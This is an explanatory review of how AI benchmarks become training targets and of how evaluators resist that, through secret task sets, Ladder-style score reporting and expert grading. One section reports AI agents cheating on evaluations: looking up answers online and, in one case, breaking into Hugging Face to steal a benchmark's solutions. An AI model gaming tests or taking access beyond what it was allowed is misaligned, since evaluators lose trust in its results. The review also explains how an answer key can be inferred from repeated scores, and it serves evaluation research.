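# Measuring AI on consequential tasks without giving developers a training target

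## How a measurement of AI becomes a training target

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, made up of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. It lets people compare one model with another, or with last year's. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato et al., 2025), a review of about 110 critical studies, traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that surveyors used as a fixed point for measuring heights. Developers run benchmarks during training to see whether a change has helped, and they quote the results when they release a model. Regulators have begun to rely on benchmarks too. Under the European Union's AI Act, they will help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risks.

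Most well-known benchmarks are component-skill benchmarks, which test one narrow ability with many short items that a computer can score automatically. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, GSM8K of grade-school math problems, and HumanEval of short programming exercises. These benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to repeat. A consequential task is a whole piece of work whose completion would matter in the world, such as a client project or a research result. To finish one, a model may have to work out what the client wants, find information missing from the prompt, and catch its own mistakes. High marks on short items are weak evidence that it can do this. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Eriksson and colleagues quote, made the same complaint about testing AI with professional exams, because a lawyer's job is not to answer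 bar exam questions.

Once a score matters to people, they work to raise it, and it can then go up without a matching rise in the ability it is meant to measure. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Marilyn Strathern put Goodhart's law in its more familiar form in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version specifies the mechanism, which matters for AI because a defense that works against one kind of pressure can be useless against another.

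### Four routes from a test to a model

A test can shape a model in four ways: its items leak into the training data, developers train the model on similar tasks, they choose among versions of the model by score, or they tune the software that surrounds it. The first is contamination, which means the model is exposed to the test's own items or answers, in training or during the test. The other three are targeting, which means training or tuning a model to do well on a known kind of test, with or without access to its items. It is a mistake to lump all four together as cheating, as people often do. Nobody defends contamination, though it can happen by accident, while much targeting is ordinary engineering, even if it is usually deliberate.

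**Leaked items.** Developers train models on large amounts of text from the web, and test questions end up there. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct way to detect leaked questions in base models, which have been through the first phase of training but not the later tuning. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing past its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test word for word, with the correct answers, though none of that text was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way, including a typo ("examble") in one of the problems, and 85% of the question-answering test OpenBookQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 0% of OpenBookQA.

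The researchers then recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average dropped from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models compared. This adjustment is harsh because a model might have solved some of those items unaided, so the 16.6-point drop is better read as an upper limit on what the detected leaks contributed.

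A test's grading rules can leak, as well as its questions. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, is to harmonize a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. When researchers prompted the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for that task, it listed four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden grading tests. An automatic judge also flagged apparent knowledge of hidden rules in the model's normal attempts at 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. Outsiders have to infer leaks from a model's behavior because they cannot inspect the training data, and most developers publish no figures on how much of it overlaps with the tests, as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues noted in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2025).

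**Similar tasks.** A developer who never uses a test's items can still train on thousands of tasks that resemble them. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) write that this is "not a malpractice," but that it distorts comparisons between models. Among 56 base models, they found that those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K for the same amount of computing in the initial training. The lead vanished when they gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks, and they could recreate it by giving that training to only some of the old models. Most of the newer models' apparent progress therefore came from familiarity with the kind of question.

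Those models are old now, but the pattern has turned up again. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) examined versions of one Qwen math model that various teams had trained further for reasoning. In the teams' reported results, these versions led the original by 27 points on average. Once Wang and Heckel had made all the models equally familiar with the tests, nearly the whole gap disappeared. The exception was a version trained on the outputs of a much stronger model, which kept its lead. Extra training therefore sometimes adds an ability that survives the correction, but readers cannot tell from the raw score when it has.

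Some developers train for a kind of test but try to keep the test's own items out of the training data. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked its 1,535 training tasks for copies and close paraphrases of 3,251 items from a dozen groups of benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench.

The border between the two is blurry in places. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studied training examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. No single standard filtering method removed more than 6.5% of the examples the team had found. The team also split a reasoning benchmark, MuSR, in half and trained a model on reworded versions of one half. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half, and by about as much on the half the model had never seen. It did not change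 on a related test of detective puzzles, though that comparison is weaker than it looks because the model was close to guessing on the puzzles before the training. A gain like this is more than memorization but less than a general skill, since it extends to unseen items in the same benchmark but not much further.

Altered tasks provide similar evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of 89 coding tasks from a familiar benchmark, but 68.0% after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. The drop could come from remembered solutions or narrow practice, and some of it may occur only because the changed tasks are harder.

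**Choosing versions by score.** Near the end of development, a company usually has several candidate versions of a model. If it tests them all and releases the one that scores best, the test has shaped the product even though nobody trained on it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta tested 27 private versions there in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and the site's rules let favored companies publish only their best result. To measure the advantage this gives, the researchers, several of whom worked at the rival developer Cohere, entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The gap between the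 identical copies is well within the margin of error, so a company that can enter many times and publish only its best result can get a higher score by chance.

Developers can raise a model's score by tuning the software around it. A model that does long tasks works inside a program, known as a harness or scaffold, that supplies its tools, decides what text it sees and handles errors. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, the coding tool that its developer Anthropic sells. That difference is larger than the 4.9 points separating six leading models in the standardized harness. In a controlled comparison on GAIA, a test of general assistant work, changing only the harness moved one model's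 accuracy by as much as 28 points (Starace, 2026, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*). Developers know their own models best and tune accordingly. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that companies' own scores consistently exceed the best that open-source harnesses achieve. Whether this counts as inflation depends on what the customer gets. People who pay for Claude Code get the harness along with the model, so for them the higher number may be the more accurate one. This reasoning doesn't apply to a harness that exists only to produce a score.

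### Which scores reach the public

Developers also decide which results to advertise. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counts 231 different benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 major developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular, the math competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Readers who want to compare models from two companies will often find no benchmark that both reported.

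Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench was built to test coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that cited it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or agent work, and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence." For 36 of the benchmarks, the developer reporting a score had helped to create the test. Criticism seems to have little effect on which benchmarks developers advertise. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark came after the report.

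Baack and colleagues treat the advertised benchmarks as a selection from a larger set that companies run internally. They cite earlier work for this claim rather than measuring it themselves, and their analysis leaves out the longer technical documents that accompany many releases. Still, the fragmentation is hard to reconcile with a common reporting standard. Public scores are a subset chosen by companies that have a commercial interest in the choice.

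### The 2023 call for consequential tasks

In November 2023 the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered to fund benchmarks that measure how close AI agents could get to performing "consequential real-world tasks" (Cotra, 2023, *Two New Requests for Proposals*). An agent here is a language model joined to a program that carries out the actions the model selects, for instance in a web browser. Some experts at the time expected agents to outperform professionals at virtually everything within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Benchmark results could leave both groups' views unchanged, because nearly all the tests consisted of self-contained questions, games or simple errands on the web. Open Philanthropy wanted tests on which strong performance would give skeptics reason to worry and weak performance would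 somewhat reassure the experts who were already worried.

The call asked for three properties above all, the "three Cs."

The first C is construct validity, or how closely a measurement reflects what it is meant to measure. The funder's example was an interview question about life satisfaction, which an unhappy person might answer cheerfully to make a good impression. Eriksson and colleagues describe an image classifier that appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but was detecting the chest drains that doctors had already inserted to treat them. For agents, the funder wanted to measure their likely impact on the world, so it preferred tasks that come up in real professions.

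At least the hardest tasks also had to be consequential, and should take an expert in a common, well-paid profession a few hours or more. As an extreme case, the call cited AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to tell an AI system to make a million dollars and see whether it does. A success could be interpreted without a theory of intelligence.

The final request in the call was for a continuous scale. Scores on several benchmarks had recently jumped from below 10% to above 50%, too abruptly to be much use as a warning. The call's suggestions were partial credit and task sets that range from easy to very hard, perhaps graded by how long each task takes a person. A measure now in wide use, the time horizon, builds on that last idea. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%, and it is estimated from the model's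 successes and failures on tasks of many lengths.

Open Philanthropy was ready to give up four other properties to get these. A benchmark did not have to be cheap to run; a single task could take hours and cost thousands of dollars. Scoring did not have to be cheap and objective, so human judges were acceptable. Results did not have to be exactly reproducible, since a task that involves real people will never unfold the same way twice. Finally, ten or twenty tasks would be enough, whereas WebArena, an existing test of web errands, had 812. The call had funded $25 million in grants by the time it closed in July 2024. A companion call covered other kinds of evidence, including randomized trials of people working with AI.

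None of the three Cs covers what happens when developers train for the test, and if anything they increase the incentive to do so. Few companies would train a model to excel at trivia for its own sake, but a model that can earn a million dollars is valuable even if no benchmark measures it. The funder considered whether such benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI and judged that the benefits outweighed the risk. That judgment doesn't settle how informative a score remains once developers have trained for the benchmark.

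### How much one can learn from a score

Call this the informational value of a score: how much one can learn from it about performance on work outside the test. A small model with invented numbers helps to pin the idea down. Suppose that

score = general ability + test-specific gain + noise

where general ability is what carries over to untested work, the test-specific gain comes from the four routes above, and noise is luck. Suppose also that the three vary independently from one AI model to the next. Informational value is then the share of the variation in scores that ability explains, with variation measured as variance, the square of the standard deviation.

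Without test-specific gain, scores vary only with ability and noise. If these have standard deviations of 10 and 4 points, ability explains 10² / (10² + 4²) = 100/116, or about 86%, of the variation in scores. If developers then target the test to different degrees, so that the gain has a standard deviation of 15 points, the share falls to 100 / (100 + 225 + 16) = 100/341, or about 29%. If the quantities follow bell curves, a model that leads another by 10 points is on average 8.6 points more able when the test is clean, but only 2.9 points more able when it has been targeted.

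Targeting distorts the ranking when some models gain more from it than others. If it added exactly 20 points to every model, the order would stay the same, though anyone comparing this year's scores with last year's would see progress that had not happened. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give all models the same practice before testing to try to make the gains equal, so that they cancel. Choosing among versions can also raise a model's score. If a company tests 27 equally good versions and publishes the best score, luck adds about two standard deviations on average, or 8 points here.

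These figures assume that practice for the test improves nothing else. If it makes a model just as much better at other work, the gain counts as ability, and the share becomes 325/341, about 95%. This is higher than the original 86% because the models now differ more in real ability while the noise is unchanged. If only a fraction *t* of each point gained carries over, the quantity of interest is ability plus *t* times the gain, and the score explains (100 + 225*t*)² / [341 × (100 + 225*t*²)] of its variation. That is about 57% when a fifth carries over and 85% when half does. A test can therefore remain informative despite a lot of targeting if a decent part of the practice transfers, at least when it transfers equally well for every developer, which is a generous assumption.

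So little is lost *if* the gain carries over. The later disputes about training on consequential tasks turn on that "if."

One could try to settle the matter by applying factor analysis to existing scores. Psychologists have used this method since Charles Spearman in 1904 to separate what many tests share from what is peculiar to each, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) recounts. AI benchmarks share a great deal. In a factor analysis in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The research organization Epoch AI, on its *benchmark correlations* page, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even when the two come from different categories.

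These numbers are less reassuring than they look. If a developer trains hard for all the popular benchmarks at once, its scores will rise together, and the shared effort will look like shared ability in the analysis. The data may also reflect developers' own priorities. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found a second, much smaller component, jokingly named after Anthropic's Claude models. It is associated with strength at agent tasks and weakness at vision and perhaps math. Finding out whether a gain carries over requires testing models on work that developers were not training for, or on work so close to the real task that training for the test also improves performance on the task.

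Evaluators have four main designs for measuring AI on consequential tasks without giving developers a training target. With a secret task set, the evaluator withholds the test items from developers and the public. In expert grading, specialists judge open-ended work, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. An uplift trial is a randomized experiment that compares what people achieve with AI to what a control arm achieves without it. Deployment telemetry records how people use AI systems in real work and how that work turns out.

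## The case for secret task sets

Evaluators keep their tasks secret because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a contaminated model to a student who peeked at the questions before an exam, and whose perfect score therefore means little.

Keeping a test secret prevents its items from leaking, which is the first of the four ways a test can shape a model. Baidu's model could not have reproduced HumanEval if the test had never left its makers' servers. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to choose among versions by score, since they have to ask the evaluator for every score and the evaluator can refuse. It doesn't stop them from tuning harnesses, or from practicing on similar tasks if they know what kind to expect.

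One of Epoch AI's tests keeps even the kind of task secret, using puzzles from a game that Epoch AI has not named. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that models have become better at the puzzles, although developers seem unlikely to have trained them on that game. The improvement is fairly good evidence of an ability that carries over to new work, and a public test could hardly provide such evidence.

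### Who holds the questions

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, publishes detailed rules for guarding its ARC-AGI tests. In the first two versions, the model sees a few examples of a pattern applied to a grid and must produce the right grid for a new case. In the third, it plays an unfamiliar game without instructions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that people write the tasks, which draw on basic knowledge that children typically have before age four. These puzzles are not consequential tasks, but the same rules could protect a set of client projects.

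ARC Prize sorts its tasks by who may see them. Anyone can download the public tasks and train on them. The semi-private tasks are for testing commercial models, which run on computers outside ARC Prize's control, so the nonprofit has to send each task over the internet. It requires the companies to sign zero-data-retention agreements, which forbid them to keep the prompts. It also switches off web search, because a model's search queries could reveal a task. Even so, it acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time." The private tasks go to only a few trusted parties, and ARC Prize uses them to rank the entries in its competition for open-source solutions. The commercial models that most people use are therefore tested on questions that have already passed through several companies' servers, not on the best-guarded ones.

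Some of ARC Prize's donors are AI companies, but its policy gives sponsors no access to either hidden set. ARC Prize also tests commercial models only from companies that bring in more than $10 million a month. Its reasoning is that a company with many paying customers is under pressure to build a model that is good at more than ARC's puzzles.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can sometimes test a model without sending its questions to anyone. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose newest notices call it CAISSI. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model themselves. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the Chinese company's model on its own cloud servers and sent no queries to Z.ai, but it had to reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. The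 Chinese developers therefore cannot see CAISI's secret tasks, while whether the tasks stay secret from the American developers depends on what those services record.

A pilot in August 2026 showed a way to protect both the evaluators' prompts and the developer's model. Google DeepMind loaded a model into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the machine's operator. Outside evaluators loaded their prompts into the same enclave, and the model answered them there. Google could not see the prompts or the responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's parameters. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and that the unreleased prompts came from the industry consortium MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. In a 2024 rehearsal,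 Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had used only the old model GPT-2 and public data.

This was a small model answering prompts, and an agent that works for hours with many tools would probably be harder to contain in an enclave. The enclaves also ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on cryptography and hardware to keep the company from seeing their prompts. Still, an enclave is meant to make it impossible for a developer to look, which a contract can only forbid. CAISI (2026) signed an agreement with OpenMined in March to research such methods. NIST has also launched a program that tests models on blind datasets, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports.

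### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access

FrontierMath is a task set kept secret from the public, but OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, has most of the answers. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build the set from original math problems that typically take a researcher in the field several hours each. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and received the statements and solutions for all but a portion that Epoch held back. Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

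Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and did not get it until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a record score on the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it ran its own test on held-back problems.

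Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI had by early 2026. In Tiers 1–3, the main set, OpenAI had all 290 problem statements but only 237 of the solutions. In Tier 4, the hardest problems, it had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 problems entirely. A statement is still useful to a developer without its solution, because the developer could pay mathematicians to solve the problem or train the model on that area of mathematics.

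Secret tasks can also reach a developer during ordinary use. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that when technical trouble interrupted a test of GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch staff ran the Tier 4 problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. The statements of the withheld problems, but not the solutions, therefore passed through OpenAI's product.

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should do better on the problems it has than on the others. On Tier 4 they did worse. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI has (18%) and 10 of the 20 that it doesn't (50%), which Epoch described as "no evidence of over-fitting." GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the second. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, solving 52% of them and 42% of the others. Epoch reports that neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro is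 statistically significant.

These figures give no sign of misuse, but they cannot rule out a moderate advantage. For Tiers 1–3, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 5 points higher on the withheld problems to about 25 points higher on the problems OpenAI has. On Tier 4, the withheld problems may be easier, which would hide any benefit from having seen the others. Testing a rival's model would help, since no rival has had access to either group. If the rival's model also scored about 30 points higher on the withheld problems, OpenAI's access would have gained it nothing. If the rival's model scored 50 points higher on them, OpenAI's model would look about 20 points too strong on the problems OpenAI has.

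In June 2026 Epoch released a second version with 338 problems, 12 of them public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that the update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Mistakes can last a long time in a set that outsiders cannot read. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the set.

### Gaps between public and secret scores

CAISI's main secret test in software is PortBench, which its staff built. The model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. The score depends on how many hidden checks the new program passes. CAISI also runs SWE-bench Verified, a public test in which models fix bugs from real software projects. The scores below, in percent, come from CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 and its May 2026 evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

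| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (secret) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and by 36 on the secret one. Z.ai had ranked its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro roughly matching American models released two months earlier, but across CAISI's whole suite it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to the suite in advance, so it could not have selected tests because DeepSeek did badly on them.

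The two tests contain different tasks, and one may separate strong models from weak ones better than the other, so the difference between the two columns doesn't measure how much leaked items inflated the public scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same pair of scores as DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges that CAISI has made public, where it scored 32% against 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. The results do show that the benchmarks DeepSeek chose made its model look better than it is, but not whether the cause was leaked items, practice on similar tasks, or a weakness in some kinds of work that those benchmarks did not cover.

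To isolate the effect of leaks, an evaluator needs public and secret tasks of the same kind and of known relative difficulty. ARC Prize comes close to this. It verifies an outside team's score only if the results on public and semi-private tasks agree to within a set margin. The margin is 3 percentage points for ARC-AGI-2, because the two sets are nearly equal in difficulty. It is 10 points for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier, and 15 for ARC-AGI-3, where they are harder. A team that trained heavily on the public tasks would tend to fail the check.

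ARC Prize also tracks how the gap between public and semi-private scores changes over time. Developers can overfit to the public tasks more easily, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks are leaking too. This check doesn't work for a model that solves nearly every task, since its gap will be close to zero whether or not any tasks have leaked.

### Why a sealed set wears out

Even if the questions stay secret, every reported score reveals a little about the answers. Suppose a developer can submit answers to a secret test of 100 yes-or-no questions as often as it likes. It answers "yes" to everything and scores 52, then changes only the first answer to "no." The right answer to that question is "no" if the score rises to 53 and "yes" if it falls to 51. By repeating this for each question, the developer can learn the whole answer key in about a hundred submissions.

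AI companies submit models rather than answer sheets, and few would do anything this crude. But picking the best of many submissions can have a similar effect, even if nobody plans it. Suppose a developer submits 100 versions of a model, all of which answer 100 questions by tossing a coin. Most will score between 45 and 55, but the best will probably score 62 or 63, and the developer will want to publish that score. A more determined developer could reverse every answer from the versions that scored below 50, which would raise the average score to about 54, and then have all 100 versions vote on each question. The majority would be right on about 79 of the 100 questions, but the same procedure would still score about 50 on new ones.

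*The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, describes an attack of this kind and a defense against it. Their Ladder method shows only the best score so far, and updates it only when a new submission beats it by more than a fixed step. It also rounds the new score to a multiple of that step. A developer whose submission falls short sees the old score again and learns almost nothing. With a step of 10 points, the developer who changes one answer at a time never sees the score move. If the first coin-tossing version is displayed as 50, a lucky later one will probably raise the displayed score to 60, where it will almost certainly stay. The developer can't tell which of the other versions did slightly better than chance, so it can't select those versions and combine them.

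Blum and Hardt prove a guarantee for *n* test items drawn at random from some larger population and *k* submissions, each of which may depend on all the earlier feedback. With high probability, the displayed score always stays within a constant multiple of

(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3)

of the score that the best submission so far would get on the whole population. Since *k* appears only inside a logarithm, a hundred times as many submissions barely loosens the bound. If the evaluator reports every score exactly, an attacker can push the error up in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), which grows tenfold for the same increase until it reaches its ceiling.

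The guarantee is much weaker for the small sets that evaluators tend to use for consequential work. Without its logarithm and constant, the bound is 5 percentage points for 8,000 items but 37 for 20, the number of Tier 4 problems that Epoch withheld. The guarantee also assumes that the items never leak, and it covers only other items from the same population, so it does not establish whether a good score means good work outside that population.

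When a task set is small, giving developers few scores is the more practical defense. ARC Prize tells companies not to treat its evaluations as a development tool or expect repeated feedback. It also chooses which models to test, partly to limit how often it sends out the hidden tasks.

The other defense is to replace the tasks. ARC Prize releases a new version of its test roughly once a year, so it matters less that a set has passed through many companies' servers. Rapid progress also forces replacement. In 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported semi-private scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with an adapter designed for OpenAI's models, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from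 one step to the next (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). Changing the harness thus raised the score on the same test by 37 points, which keeping the tasks secret would not have prevented.

A small nonprofit can write new puzzles every year, but it is much harder to keep replacing problems that take an expert days, or projects like those in the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance jobs.

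Epoch has turned to questions that need less protection because nobody knows the answers. Its newer collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, contains unsolved problems whose proposed solutions can be checked by a computer program. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch is the sole owner this time and retires each problem once someone solves it. It sells access to the checking programs to anyone, though OpenAI was the only buyer as of the launch in July 2026. A company could train its model against these programs, but it would generally have to discover new mathematics to get a solution accepted, so little would be lost.

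Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) publishes its whole test, including the code. The set contains 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model trained only on data from before then cannot have memorized the solutions. For later models, Epoch can drop any problems solved before their training data ended and compare all models on the rest. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none. Such a test shrinks as mathematicians and AI systems solve the problems, and few professions have a stock of unsolved tasks whose answers a computer can check.

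### Looking up the answers during the test

An agent with internet access may be able to find a benchmark's answers while it works, even if it never trained on them. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used a language model to help inspect the logs from four of the benchmarks. They found that many agents took shortcuts, such as looking up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, and finding the correct answer there.

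CAISI found the same behavior when it searched its own logs in 2025. On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, GPT-5 succeeded three times and o3 once by finding solutions online. Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's tests, but attempts were much more common. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. An evaluator therefore has to keep the answers from the model as well as from its developer.

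These findings strengthen the case for secret sets, which have no public answer key to look up. But the answers must also be unpublished, and keeping the questions secret does not ensure that. When a secret test uses real software bugs, for example, the fixes are already online. Original problems can have the same weakness. Epoch lets models search the web during FrontierMath because the problems are not public and mathematicians read papers too. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one Tier 4 problem, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

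Whether that counts as cheating depends on what the test is for. A client would be happy for a mathematician to find the answer in a paper, but an evaluator measuring original reasoning would not. Switching off the internet, as ARC Prize does, works for puzzles, but most professionals need to look things up, so an agent without access isn't doing quite the same job. For the Erdős problems, Epoch instead gives models an offline collection of mathematics papers, so they can do research but can't find a solution that someone posted last week.

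## The case for expert grading of open-ended work

A developer that knows what kind of tasks a secret test contains can write similar ones and train on them, as long as a program can score the attempts. But for much professional work, only people in the field can judge the result, such as whether a legal memo would persuade a partner or a slide deck would help a board decide. Supporters of expert grading argue that this makes open-ended work a good basis for a test, because it is hard to train a model on tasks that are hard to score.

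The argument depends on how reinforcement learning works. A model makes many attempts at a task, a scorer rates each one, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 ratings and an expert takes an hour over each. The ratings would take about fifty people a year, while a computer can run 100,000 software tests cheaply. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three metrics, all weighted toward programming and math, which developers have targeted and where they can check answers automatically. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to verify.

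Expert grading arguably also has better construct validity, because a professional can notice faults that would lead a client to reject the work, even if nobody thought to list them in advance. One example is a correct analysis of a question the client didn't ask.

### From a brief to a score

The best-documented example is OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, the researchers chose the occupations that pay the most in total wages, leaving out those whose work is mostly physical. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

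Suppose OpenAI hires a financial analyst to write one of these tasks. She must have at least four years of experience (the average expert had 14) and pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. She picks a piece of work like those she does in her job, such as comparing three suppliers' bids. She writes the request, attaches the spreadsheets that go with it, and submits her own finished report. She estimates that the job takes six hours. If the median wage in her occupation is $50 an hour, OpenAI values the task at $300. Other experts then review the task at least three times (five on average), and she revises it in response to their comments.

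An AI model gets the same request and spreadsheets as the human analyst and produces three reports in separate runs. Three other analysts compare each report with hers, without labels showing who or what wrote them. Each comparison takes more than an hour, and the model goes through nine on this task. If it wins three, ties one and loses five, its share of wins and ties is 4/9, or 44%. OpenAI repeats this for 220 tasks, five from each occupation, and averages the results. It has published the requests and files for those 220 tasks.

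Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, with graders rating 47.6% of its deliverables as good as the human's or better. Among OpenAI's own models, the win rate rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. All these models are now more than a year old, so the numbers are more useful for studying the grading than for judging what AI can do today. OpenAI could keep using the scale for newer models by replacing the human's work with a stronger model's once the human becomes too easy to beat.

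The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to larger jobs. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025, with 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The best agent in the first round reached 2.5%. At about the same time, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat professionals on nearly half of GDPval. Since the two tests use similar standards, most of the gap probably comes from the choice of work.

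*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their core business. Companies tend to describe what they want loosely and leave constraints unstated, so the team drew out the requirements, wrote them up as tasks with scoring criteria, and then checked and revised the tasks in several rounds. The best combination of model and software, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex, so expert-written criteria do not remove the harness effect. Results also varied by field, from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources.

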